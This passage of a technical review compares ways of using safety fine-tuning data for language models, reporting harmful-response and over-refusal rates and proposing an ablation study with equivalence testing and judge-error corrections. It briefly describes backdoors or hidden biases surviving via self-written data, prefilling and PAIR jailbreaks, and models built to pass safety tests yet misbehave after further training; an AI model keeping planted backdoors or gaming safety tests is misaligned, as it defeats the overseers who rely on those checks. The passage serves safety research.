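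The effect mostly disappeared when the model that wrote the numbers and the model that learned from them had different origins. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically by showing that if two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on one model's outputs moves the other towards it in general, whatever the outputs are about. A guard model that reads each example separately would have nothing to detect.

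Self-written safety data always meets the condition of a shared origin. If the model writes the data in its ordinary state, it can't pick up a new trait this way, because it would only be learning to resemble itself. But the data could help it keep a fault it already has. A hidden bias, or a backdoor planted before release, might survive fine-tuning better with self-written data than with data from an unrelated model. The same mechanism could also help preserve refusals, even when the text has nothing to do with safety.

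Refusal steering is closer to the owl experiment, because the model writes under an instruction that the training data leaves out. The instruction labels the request as harmful, so the responses may pass on a general suspicion of users along with the refusals. This suspicion could contribute to the over-refusal that Fu and colleagues observed. Nobody seems to have tested this, though, and imitation of the refusals could also explain the over-refusal.

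Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced it to a small number of words or digits where models with different traits would have chosen differently. Leaving those out of the training mostly prevented the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to prevent it. A developer worried about hidden faults could have a different model reword the safety data, but the data would then be less like the model's own writing.

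## How the examples enter training

Developers usually train a model to reproduce the exact words of each safety example. They can instead train it to match a set of probabilities, or have it write new responses throughout training. This choice can affect the result as much as who writes the examples.

### Four ways to use the same 500 examples

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in turn: code generation, summarising German texts and answering science questions. During each task, they mixed the same 500 examples from WildJailbreak into 5,000 task examples. Of these 500, 350 pair a refusal with a harmful request, and the other 150 pair a helpful answer with a harmless prompt that looks like a jailbreak. GPT-3.5 wrote these responses for the original dataset.

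The training loss was

$$L=\mathrm{CE}_{\text{task}}+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_\theta(x),z\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning. In the middle term, *y* is the stored response to the prompt *x*. In the last term, *z* is the logits, or raw scores, that the released model gave to every possible next token at each point in that response. MSE is the mean squared difference between those scores and the current model's scores, $f_\theta(x)$. Setting α and β each to 0 or 1 gives four versions of the training.

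Suppose a stored refusal begins with "I", and the released model would begin with "I" 60% of the time, "Sorry" 35% and "Sure" 5%. Training on the stored response pushes the probability of "I" towards 100%, while training on the released model's scores keeps all three probabilities where they were, including the 5% for "Sure".

The table gives results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. The harmful-response rate comes from 240 HarmBench requests. The over-refusal rate comes from 500 prompts in OR-Bench-hard, the hardest of OR-Bench's harmless prompts.

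| Replay | Mistral, harmful | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama 3, harmful | Llama 3, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| None | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Stored responses | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Released model's scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Fine-tuning on stored responses nearly eliminated harmful responses in both models, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless prompts. Llama 3 already refused most of OR-Bench-hard before fine-tuning, so its increase in over-refusal is easier to see on XSTest. Its over-refusal rate there was 4.8% before fine-tuning, 24.9% after fine-tuning with stored responses and 4.5% after fine-tuning with the released model's scores.

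Using both kinds of target worked better for Llama 3 than for Mistral. Adding the scores reduced Llama 3's over-refusal on XSTest from 24.9% to 10.5% and hardly changed its harmful-response rate. Mistral's over-refusal fell by six points, but its safety also fell by about six points.

These differences are much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured for one task order. The pattern also appeared in a smaller test on Google's Gemma 2, where using stored responses raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard from 79.0% to 91.6% and using the released model's scores raised it to 82.4%. Task performance hardly changed, with Mistral's final code score between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four versions.

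### Preserving a model preserves its faults

Matching the released model's scores preserves its behaviour, good or bad. For Mistral, it prevented the rise from 52.1% to 69.6%, but the model still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. This is close to what theory predicts for a model's own unedited responses, which can bring a model back to its starting point but not much beyond it.

Fine-tuning Llama 3 without replay made it much less safe, but also cut its over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard from 72.4% to 11.1%. Matching the released model's scores restored both the safety and the needless refusals.

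The choice of baseline therefore matters when a study reports over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado describe an earlier study, *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025), which matched a model's earlier scores while fine-tuning it on a single task. This reduced harmful compliance and preserved performance on the new task, but the model over-refused more than after ordinary fine-tuning. In the table above, both models also refuse more with score matching than without replay, but most of that difference comes from the models returning to how they behaved at release.

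Stored responses, by contrast, seem to teach a new way of refusing. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado calculated the *refusal direction*, the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Removing that direction from the released Llama 3 eliminated 69% of its refusals of harmful requests. Removing it eliminated 71% after training on the released model's scores but only 6% after training on stored responses, though the latter version had refused every harmful prompt in the test. Its refusals might depend on a different direction or on another layer of the model, which the experiment did not examine.

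A more balanced set of examples reduced over-refusal but increased harmful responses. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts on Mistral for two of the task orders, in the version that used both targets. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other. Harmful responses rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, respectively. This is relevant to GR-SAP because Fang and colleagues ask the model only for requests it should refuse.

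### Why this is not a test of authorship

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the same GPT-3.5 responses for both kinds of replay, but with different targets at each word. The released model didn't write any of the training text. Instead, they calculated its scores at each point in GPT-3.5's responses.

The two losses are also on different scales. Cross-entropy depends on the probability of one token, while the squared difference averages over the whole vocabulary, so giving each term a weight of 1 doesn't make them equally strong. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not try other weights. A stronger or weaker pull towards the released model's scores could have changed the balance between safety and over-refusal.

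Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept a harmful prompt only if the released model refused it, and a harmless one only if the model answered it. This favoured preserving the model's existing behaviour. It also meant the released model's scores came from prompts it already handled well, which may be why Mistral ended slightly safer than it began.

This selection also makes the success of the stored responses more surprising. Mistral's harmful-response rate fell by 51 points, although none of the 350 refusals answered a request that it had failed during selection. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, by contrast, Llama 3 gained little from its own data until that data included revised responses to difficult requests. Training can evidently make a model safer even without correcting its failures.

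A plausible but inferred reason is that Mistral could learn from GPT-3.5's wording even where it already refused. If a model would already refuse in its own words, training on its own refusal changes its weights little, but a differently worded refusal still produces a large loss and so a large change in the weights. Unfamiliar text would therefore help developers who want to change a model but hinder those who want to preserve it. The training settings could also explain much of the contrast. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used LoRA with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, 100 times the rate in GR-SAP, although LoRA usually needs higher rates than training all the weights.

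### Training on responses the model writes as it learns

Self-written data comes from the current model only at the start of training, because the examples stay fixed while the weights change. *On-policy training* avoids this by sampling responses from the model as it changes.

Fu and colleagues developed a method of this kind called OPSA for reasoning models. The model being trained, called the student, writes a response to a prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, reads the same response with an added instruction. For harmful prompts, the instruction is to refuse, and for harmless ones it is to answer helpfully. At each token *t*, training reduces the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token:

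$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\,|\,c,x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,P_{\text{student}}(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here *c* is the added instruction and $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far. If the student starts to comply with a harmful request, the teacher's probabilities show how a model instructed to refuse would continue from that point. In practice, Fu and colleagues averaged this divergence with its reverse, with the teacher and student swapped.

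They compared OPSA with training on fixed self-written data made by the ThinkSafe method. Both used prompts from the same source and retrained all the weights. Each cell lists the fixed-data result first and the on-policy result second.

| Model | Harmful-response rate | Over-refusal | Reasoning and coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0% / 15.4% | 14.8% / 6.4% | 44.3% / 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8% / 3.9% | 4.6% / 11.9% | 67.8% / 72.0% |
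| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% / 1.9% | 8.1% / 6.2% | 83.3% / 86.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0% / 32.3% | 13.9% / 6.3% | 57.6% / 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.0% / 8.8% | 8.0% / 4.1% | 71.1% / 71.8% |

On-policy training scored an average of 4.00 points higher on a composite safety score, which combines three tests of harmful responses with two of over-refusal, and 3.04 points higher on accuracy. The composite score improved for all five models, but Qwen3-1.7B refused far more harmless prompts, and Qwen3-8B gave slightly more harmful responses. More than half of the average gain in accuracy came from one coding test, HumanEval. On another, MBPP, on-policy training did slightly worse on average.

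On-policy training kept its advantage with a tenth of the prompts, leading by 8.3 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 5.5 on R1-Distill-1.5B. Each version had only one run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The two methods differ in their training signal as well as in whether the responses are newly generated. Fixed data gives the model one target word at each position, while the teacher gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The teacher is also instructed to be helpful on harmless prompts, an instruction the fixed data lacked, and this alone could explain much of the reduction in over-refusal. Training on fixed responses with the same teacher's probabilities would have separated the effect of new responses from the effects of the teacher.

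The direction of the KL divergence affects both safety and over-refusal. Using only the divergence in the formula above, without its reverse, lowered Qwen3-0.6B's harmful-response rate from 15.4% to 11.8% but raised its over-refusal rate from 6.4% to 10.3%. This drop in harmful responses is as large as the model's entire safety gain from replacing fixed data with on-policy training.

### The teacher's instruction

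The wording of the instruction to refuse had a much larger effect. Fu and colleagues generated 30 versions and measured how often each one turned an unsafe response from the original model into a safe one. They trained three models with a weak, a medium and a strong instruction. After training with the weak instruction, which changed 11% of Qwen3-0.6B's responses, the model still gave harmful responses to 73.0% of HarmBench requests. The rate was 5.1% with the strong instruction, which changed 77.5% of responses.

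Fu and colleagues write that stronger instructions brought no corresponding increase in over-refusal, but their detailed results show one. Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% of WildBenign's harmless prompts after training with the weak instruction and 23.5% with the strong one. The other two models also refused more with the strong instruction. On-policy training thus has the same difficulty as refusal steering with fixed data.

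The instruction changes the teacher's predictions most near the start of a response. The divergence between the teacher and the original model was highest in the first 10 tokens and had mostly faded after 30. It was also high for words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". Ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed response gives no extra weight to these decisive words.

This may explain why OPSA was best at resisting *prefilling*, an attack that writes a compliant beginning for the model's response. On R1-Distill-8B, the average success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 8.2% with fixed data to 0.4% with OPSA, and on the two larger Qwen3 models it fell to zero. But against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting a request until it works, three of the five models were less safe with on-policy training than with fixed data.

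### What later studies confirm and dispute

In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran both methods on three models. They confirmed the improvement in safety, but not the improvements in over-refusal and reasoning. As before, each cell lists fixed self-written data first.

| Model | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Over-refusal | Reasoning and coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 79.5% / 88.7% | 2.6% / 10.6% | 60.3% / 59.9% |
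| Qwen3-4B | 93.0% / 96.7% | 2.8% / 6.4% | 74.1% / 73.6% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 70.4% / 93.4% | 4.2% / 12.6% | 64.8% / 65.7% |

On-policy training made all three models refuse more harmless prompts, and reasoning scores differed by less than one point. The disagreement about over-refusal may come from the tests. Liu and colleagues used XSTest and OKTest, another set of harmless prompts, while Fu and colleagues found their improvement on WildBenign. On XSTest, Fu and colleagues also found that on-policy training increased over-refusal, by 0.6 points on average.

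Liu and colleagues suggest that OPSA trains on too much of each response. The teacher can return an unsafe response to safety less often as the response gets longer, so the teacher's later predictions become a poor guide. Much of the remaining divergence concerns style or grammar. Their method limits responses to 128 tokens until the teacher becomes reliable on longer ones, and trains only on words connected with refusal or risk.

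For Qwen3-1.7B, this reduced the number of training tokens per response from about 800 to 7. The rate of safe responses rose to 91.2%, over-refusal fell to 6.2%, and accuracy rose to 61.7%. But on R1-Distill-7B, over-refusal was higher than with OPSA (14.6% against 12.6%). The same model wrote the training responses in every case, so these differences come from how the text was used in training.

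*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) also limited training to a small part of the vocabulary, using 100 harmful prompts and 50 tokens associated with refusal. The teacher was the original model with a refusal direction added to its activations, which made it refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. On seven safety tests, Qwen2.5-7B's average harmful-response rate fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, with no loss of general ability. Llama 3's fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%. The main tests did not include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which would have shown more directly whether the trained models had also learned to refuse harmless requests.

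A model with a low over-refusal rate may still answer harmless questions briefly and unhelpfully. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, found such a loss of quality in a pilot study of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text. The teacher was a copy of the model given a written set of safety principles, or constitution. After training, the model's share of safe responses on VLSBench, a test with images, rose from 68.6% to 99.5%. But on BeaverTails-V, it won 25% of helpfulness comparisons against the original model, where 50% would mean no change.

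The trained model's responses were shorter, less varied and more formulaic. In one example, a user asked about training elephants for circuses. The original model described the techniques and explained why experts consider them abusive. The trained model declined to help and offered to discuss elephant welfare instead.

Wen and colleagues trace the problem to the teacher, whose answers became short and cautious once it had the constitution. Their training used the reverse divergence, which strongly penalizes the student for giving probability to responses the teacher is unlikely to give. The student therefore lost even more variety than the teacher had. When they added a term to protect variety, the student won 45.9% of the helpfulness comparisons but lost nearly all of its safety gain on the same test.

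They address this by first fine-tuning the teacher on a mixture of cautious and more expressive responses, so that it can follow the constitution without becoming terse. They report that this improved both safety and helpfulness over the other methods they tried. The pilot study used images and an additional reward for good responses, so OPSA may not cause the same loss in text-only models. However, Fu and colleagues measured accuracy and refusals, which would not show a decline in the quality of answers to sensitive questions.

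### Surviving later fine-tuning

Most of these on-policy studies measure safety immediately after safety training. They don't test whether a model stays safe when someone then fine-tunes it on a new task.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an outside teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had included safety material throughout pre-training. The student, an ordinary model of the same size, wrote responses to safety prompts, and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next token. After further fine-tuning, the student's average harmful-response rate rose by 5.00 points, compared with 11.58 points for a model that had only ordinary safety training.

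Shang and colleagues report that the benefit required both a safety-pretrained teacher and responses written by the student. Their comparison with responses written by the teacher also reversed the direction of the KL divergence, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the text. They combined the student's own text with another model's probabilities, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado combined another model's text with the released model's own scores. The author of a response and the source of the training target are separate choices, and "self-written" describes only the first.

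### When more safety data makes a model less safe

The amount of safety data also matters, and more isn't always better. Fang and colleagues tried mixing ratios from 0 to 0.3 with safety data the model had written itself, and found that 0.1 was enough to help. When they fine-tuned OLMo 2 on GSM8K, its harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak fell from 2.94% without safety data to 1.67% at a ratio of 0.1.

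The benefit often shrank at higher ratios. Llama 3's rate on WildJailbreak after fine-tuning on GSM8K rose from 0.86% at a ratio of 0.1 to 8.07% at 0.3. After fine-tuning on MATH, it rose from 0.62% to 4.54%. Fang and colleagues saw a similar rebound in most of their tests.

They suggest that a large volume of added data causes "distributional drift", introducing noise that weakens the model's safety boundaries. This is possible, but it doesn't explain what in the examples has that effect. The total number of training examples stayed the same, so at a ratio of 0.3 Llama 3 trained on fewer maths problems (about 5,018 instead of 6,451) and three times as many safety examples. Both changes should normally help the model keep refusing harmful requests.

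Another possible explanation is that the supply of revised responses ran out. This is an inference from the method, and Fang and colleagues did not test it. Half of the safety examples should come from difficult requests, which means about 358 examples for a GSM8K run at a ratio of 0.1 and about 1,075 at 0.3. Filtering left at most about 17,500 requests. If fewer than about 6% of those had unsafe responses, there would be too few to fill that half at 0.3.

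A shortage alone can't explain the rebound, because a higher ratio never reduces the number of revised responses. The additional easy examples would also have to make the model more willing to comply, which could happen if many of them were helpful answers that the guard model had labelled safe. Training on such answers would move Llama 3 back towards its released behaviour, and its rate of 8.07% is close to the released model's 10.50%.

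The simplified model of refusing and complying shows how this could work. Suppose that only 400 difficult requests are available, that 70% of the easy responses are refusals, and that the new task exerts a constant pull of 0.01 against refusing:

| Mixing ratio | Safety examples | Revised responses among them | Share of refusals | Final refusal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 717 | 358 | 85% | 76% |
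| 0.3 | 2,150 | 400 | 76% | 73% |

Here, tripling the safety data makes the model slightly less likely to refuse. If every easy response were a refusal, tripling the data would instead raise the final probability of refusal from 91% to 98%. The shortage therefore matters only if the easy examples include enough helpful answers.

Even then, the predicted change is far smaller than the ninefold increase in Llama 3's harmful-response rate, so a shortage explains at most part of the increase. It would also do little to explain a rebound in OLMo 2, which was almost as safe without revised responses as with them. If helpful answers did cause the rebound, Llama 3 may also have refused fewer harmless requests at the higher ratio, but Fang and colleagues did not measure this.

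## Experiments that would separate the explanations

The self-written data and the original corpus in the OLMo 2 test differed in their prompts, responses and treatment of unsafe responses. An experiment that changes these separately would need about eleven versions of the training data. With two fine-tuning tasks and ten repetitions, one model would require 220 training runs, fewer than the 255 in the main comparison by Fang and colleagues.

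### Changing one thing at a time

Each version of the training data is an *arm* of the experiment. Every arm starts from the same released model and uses the same task data and training settings. Only the safety examples differ:

| Safety prompts | Safety responses | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | – |
| Original | Original | – |
| Original, without difficult requests | Original | – |
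| Original | Original, reworded by the model | – |
| Original | Another model's | Revised |
| Original | Newly written by people | – |
| Original | The model's own | Kept |
| Original | The model's own | Excluded |
| Original | The model's own | Revised |
| Self-written | The model's own | Excluded |
| Self-written | The model's own | Revised |

Fang and colleagues did not include an arm that trains on revised responses to the original prompts. This arm would be the most useful addition because it differs from the original corpus only in its responses and from the full self-written data only in its prompts.

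Every arm that includes safety examples should follow GR-SAP and draw half of them from difficult requests, meaning those that the released model answers unsafely. The original corpus should supply enough of these, since a model that fails on 1% of 50,000 harmful prompts has 500 difficult ones, and a GSM8K run needs about 358. When another model writes the responses, it should get the added instruction to refuse for the same requests as the trained model did.

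The share of refusals also has to be the same in every arm. It strongly affected over-refusal in the replay study by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, and could easily hide the effect of who wrote the responses. The simplest way to keep it constant is to give every arm the same harmless prompts with the same helpful answers, so that only the responses to harmful prompts vary.

The training sets being compared should match in number of tokens as well as number of examples, since 500 long refusals contain more text than 500 short ones. Researchers could sample several responses to each prompt and keep the one closest in length to the original.

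These rules can't hold in every arm, because excluding unsafe responses removes the difficult requests, and keeping those responses lowers the share of refusals. The arm that leaves difficult requests out of the original corpus is a fair comparison for the arms that exclude unsafe responses.

Before training, researchers should measure the perplexity of every set of responses under the released model. If rewording doesn't lower perplexity, the reworded arm doesn't test closeness to the model's own outputs. They should also check that the rewording hasn't added warnings or removed explanations.

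### What each explanation predicts

In this table, "same" means that the difference in harmful responses lies within a margin set in advance.

| Comparison | Closeness matters | Revision matters | Self-written prompts are better | No real difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts: own revised responses against original responses | Own responses safer | Same | Same | Same |
| Original responses: reworded against unchanged | Reworded safer | Same | Same | Same |
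| Original responses: with difficult requests against without | Same | Safer with them | Same | Same |
| Own revised responses: self-written prompts against original prompts | Same | Same | Self-written prompts safer | Same |

The revision explanation predicts no difference between training on the model's own refusals and training on the original ones, because the original corpus already pairs difficult requests with refusals. If the benefit comes from practising on difficult requests, GPT's refusals should provide it too. More than one explanation may be partly right, and several comparisons would then show a difference.

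The existing gap could also come from a larger share of refusals in the self-written data. If so, it would disappear here because the arms have equal shares, and the result would look like "no real difference". Rerunning the two datasets with their natural shares of refusals would test this. If the larger share is the cause, the gap should return, along with higher over-refusal.

Closeness could also have the opposite effect from the one in the table. If unfamiliar refusals change a model more, as GPT-3.5's refusals may have changed Mistral, the models trained on responses from people or another model might give the fewest harmful responses and over-refuse the most.

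### What to measure

Researchers should measure each arm's harmful-response rate, over-refusal rate and accuracy on the new task. If WildGuard selects the responses for revision, a different judge should score the results. The test prompts should come from neither corpus, which rules out WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix for OLMo 2. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate could supply harmful prompts, and XSTest and OR-Bench-hard could supply harmless ones. Researchers should still search the training data for close copies of the test prompts.

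Searching for refusal phrases is too inaccurate to replace a judge. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a phrase detector labelled under 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe responses and indirect refusals. Scoring rules also affect measured accuracy. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) raised a model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule for extracting the final answer from its text.

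Equal scores after one round of fine-tuning don't guarantee equal scores after the next. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) built models that passed the usual safety tests but misbehaved after one more training step on harmless data. They designed those models to fail, so ordinary ones may hold up better, but it would be sensible to test each arm again after fine-tuning it on a second harmless task.

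### Testing the claim "as well as"

Finding no significant difference between two datasets doesn't show that they work equally well, because a small experiment will miss most differences. An equivalence test requires evidence that they do. Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large and test whether the data rule this out in both directions. The datasets count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

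The margin needs a justification that doesn't depend on the result. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. For safety data, a natural choice is a fraction of the benefit from replaying the original corpus. That benefit was 0.35 percentage points for OLMo 2, so a margin of about 0.18 percentage points would require a substitute to preserve at least half of it.

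Choosing the equivalence margin after seeing the results makes it easy to get the desired answer. The 90% interval for OLMo 2's existing gap is roughly 0.05 to 0.15 points, counting only the variation between training runs, so the two datasets would pass as equivalent with a margin of 0.2 and fail with a margin of 0.1. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a comparison of model designs, five of ten pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 and all ten at 0.03. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains that a margin derived from the data shows which differences one can rule out but doesn't establish equivalence. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original, and none had set a numerical margin in advance.

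The arm without safety data tests whether the experiment is sensitive enough. If even that arm passes as equivalent to the arm trained on the original corpus, the experiment can't distinguish good safety data from none.

A difference can also be real but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on puzzles in English and Korean, found detectable differences between the languages for four models, all well within its 10-point margin. Self-written data could likewise be slightly better than the original corpus but equivalent in practice. A developer who cares only that the substitute is not worse can use a one-sided version of the test, called a non-inferiority test.

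### How many prompts and training runs

If the two arms use separate, independent test prompts, the number needed in each is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true harmful-response rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference). Distinguishing a rate of 0.5% from 0.6% takes about 86,000 prompts per arm, while distinguishing 10% from 12% takes about 3,800.

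Giving both arms the same prompts reduces these numbers, because prompts that both models answer safely or both answer harmfully don't show which model is safer. The bracket in the formula is then approximately *d*, the share of prompts that exactly one of the two models answers harmfully. If the true difference is zero, an equivalence test uses 1.645 + 1.28 instead of 1.96 + 0.84, and the margin instead of the difference.

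The right-hand column of the table assumes that *d* is 0.3% for the safer pair of models and 6% for the less safe pair:

| Aim | Separate prompts, per arm | Same prompts for both arms |
|---|---|---|
| Tell 0.5% from 0.6% | 86,000 | 23,500 |
| Tell 10% from 12% | 3,800 | 1,200 |
| Show that two rates near 0.5% are within 0.1 points | 85,000 | 25,700 |
| Show that two rates near 10% are within 2 points | 3,900 | 1,300 |

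A pilot study has to measure *d*, because two models with similar overall scores can still differ on many individual problems. Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 maths problems. Their scores were only 0.58 points apart, but on 17.66% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. Singh's sample-size tables use a z-value of 0.84 where a two-sided equivalence test needs 1.28, so they give 60% power instead of the stated 80% when the true difference is zero. Comparing those two versions at a margin of 2 points should take about 3,780 problems, not 2,730.

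Researchers also have to record which result belongs to which prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an equivalence test based on just three run-level averages, because the researchers had not linked each item's results across conditions.

More prompts give a better measurement of one trained model, but another run with the same kind of data might produce a safer or less safe model. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and *k* is the number of runs per arm, the variance of the difference is roughly

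$$\frac{d}{n}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{k}$$

Adding prompts does not reduce the right-hand term. If σ is 0.9 percentage points, about what Llama 3 showed when Fang and colleagues left its unsafe responses in the data, the chance of distinguishing a 10% rate from a 12% rate with three runs per arm and 1,200 shared prompts falls from 80% to about 50%. Ten runs per arm and 2,000 prompts raise it to about 84%.

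Each run should use a new sample of safety examples as well as a new random seed. Singh found that changing only the sample of text used to compress a model reversed the ranking of two compression methods in five of eight comparisons. The human-written arm would therefore require commissioning a few thousand refusals, since a GSM8K run uses about 717 safety examples.

### How often safety judges are wrong

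These calculations assume a perfect judge. If a judge catches a share *s* of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, a true harmful-response rate *h* appears as

$$h_{\text{observed}}=s\,h+f\,(1-h)$$

With a detection rate *s* of 80% and a false-alarm rate *f* of 0.5%, true rates of 0.5% and 0.6% appear as about 0.90% and 0.98%. The gap is smaller and false alarms add noise, so detecting it with separate prompts for each arm takes about 230,000 prompts per arm instead of 86,000.

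The judge's error rate can also differ between arms. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of one arm's safe responses and 0.6% of the other's, that difference alone creates a gap of 0.10 percentage points, as large as the one Fang and colleagues found.

Such differences are plausible because the style of a refusal can affect a judge's verdict. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech, people and a language-model judge labelled the same 500 responses. The judge missed 3 unsafe responses and labelled 43 of the 314 safe ones unsafe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and continued with related but harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) warns that guard models may also misjudge responses that combine a refusal with unsafe help. An arm with brief refusals could therefore score differently from one with explained refusals even if both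 were equally safe.

High agreement between judges can be misleading when most responses are safe. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a second judge agreed on 90.25% of 400 responses, but Llama Guard flagged 62 as unsafe and the second judge called 26 of those safe. Judges' results can be much closer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o flagged 9 of about 315 English responses from Llama 3, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 8. Even that difference, 0.3 percentage points, is three times OLMo 2's gap.

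Judges do worse on deliberately difficult samples. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) compares judges with people on 132 responses that people found clear-cut. These came from a sample that included extra cases where judges disagreed. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 and Llama Guard on 102. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four judges did little better than chance on responses to attacks. People had labelled only responses that another judge had flagged, so the result doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary responses.

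Some researchers combine judges. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) counts a response as unsafe if at least two of three guard models flag it. However, *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that judges often make the same mistakes, so a majority can be wrong. Also, if the panel included WildGuard, one of the judges would be the filter that selected the training data.

Human labels can correct a rate measured by an LLM judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the judge's error rates from a human-labelled sample, uses them to estimate the true rate, and calculates a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those error rates. When comparing models, each arm needs its own human-labelled sample, because using the same error rates for two models can reverse the sign of the difference between them, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge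 Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows.

For very safe models, estimating a false-alarm rate precisely enough would take a very large number of labels. It is more practical for people to check every flagged response, without knowing which arm it came from, because at an observed rate of 0.9%, 25,000 prompts produce only about 225 flagged responses per trained model. Checking a random sample of the unflagged responses would give a rough estimate of how many harmful ones the judge missed.

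### Models that would suit the experiment

The experiment needs downloadable weights and a published safety corpus, but not published pre-training data. Several models qualify:

| Model | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, after supervised fine-tuning | Direct comparison with the existing result | Harmful-response rate already near zero |
| Tülu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | Much the same safety data on a different base model, Llama 3.1 | Similar test prompts to avoid |
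| Olmo 3, chat version | Newer model with public data | Low harmful-response rate after supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3, reasoning version | More room for improvement | Format of the reasoning can affect results |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Large, recent model from another developer | 120 billion parameters, so repeated runs are expensive |

Olmo 3's reasoning version is probably the best choice among these. After supervised fine-tuning, it gave unsafe answers about 9% and 14% of the time on two tests, which is close to the range where a few thousand prompts are enough. Its responses would need reasoning of similar length and format in every arm.

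For both Olmo models, the version after supervised fine-tuning is easier to study than the finished one. The preference data for Olmo 3's chat version contains another 24,000 safety training pairs, according to figures in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026). These pairs come from CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, so tests based on those datasets would again favour the original corpus. *Olmo 3* also uses WildGuard to score its safety tests, so a study that filters with WildGuard would need to rescore the starting model with another judge.

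Researchers could instead safety-train a base model themselves, as Hsiung and colleagues did with Llama 2. They could then choose a corpus written by people, train on half of it, and stop while the model still made enough mistakes to measure. Replaying the half used for training in one arm and the held-back half in another would show whether the original corpus helps because the model has seen those exact examples before, or whether new examples from the same source work just as well.
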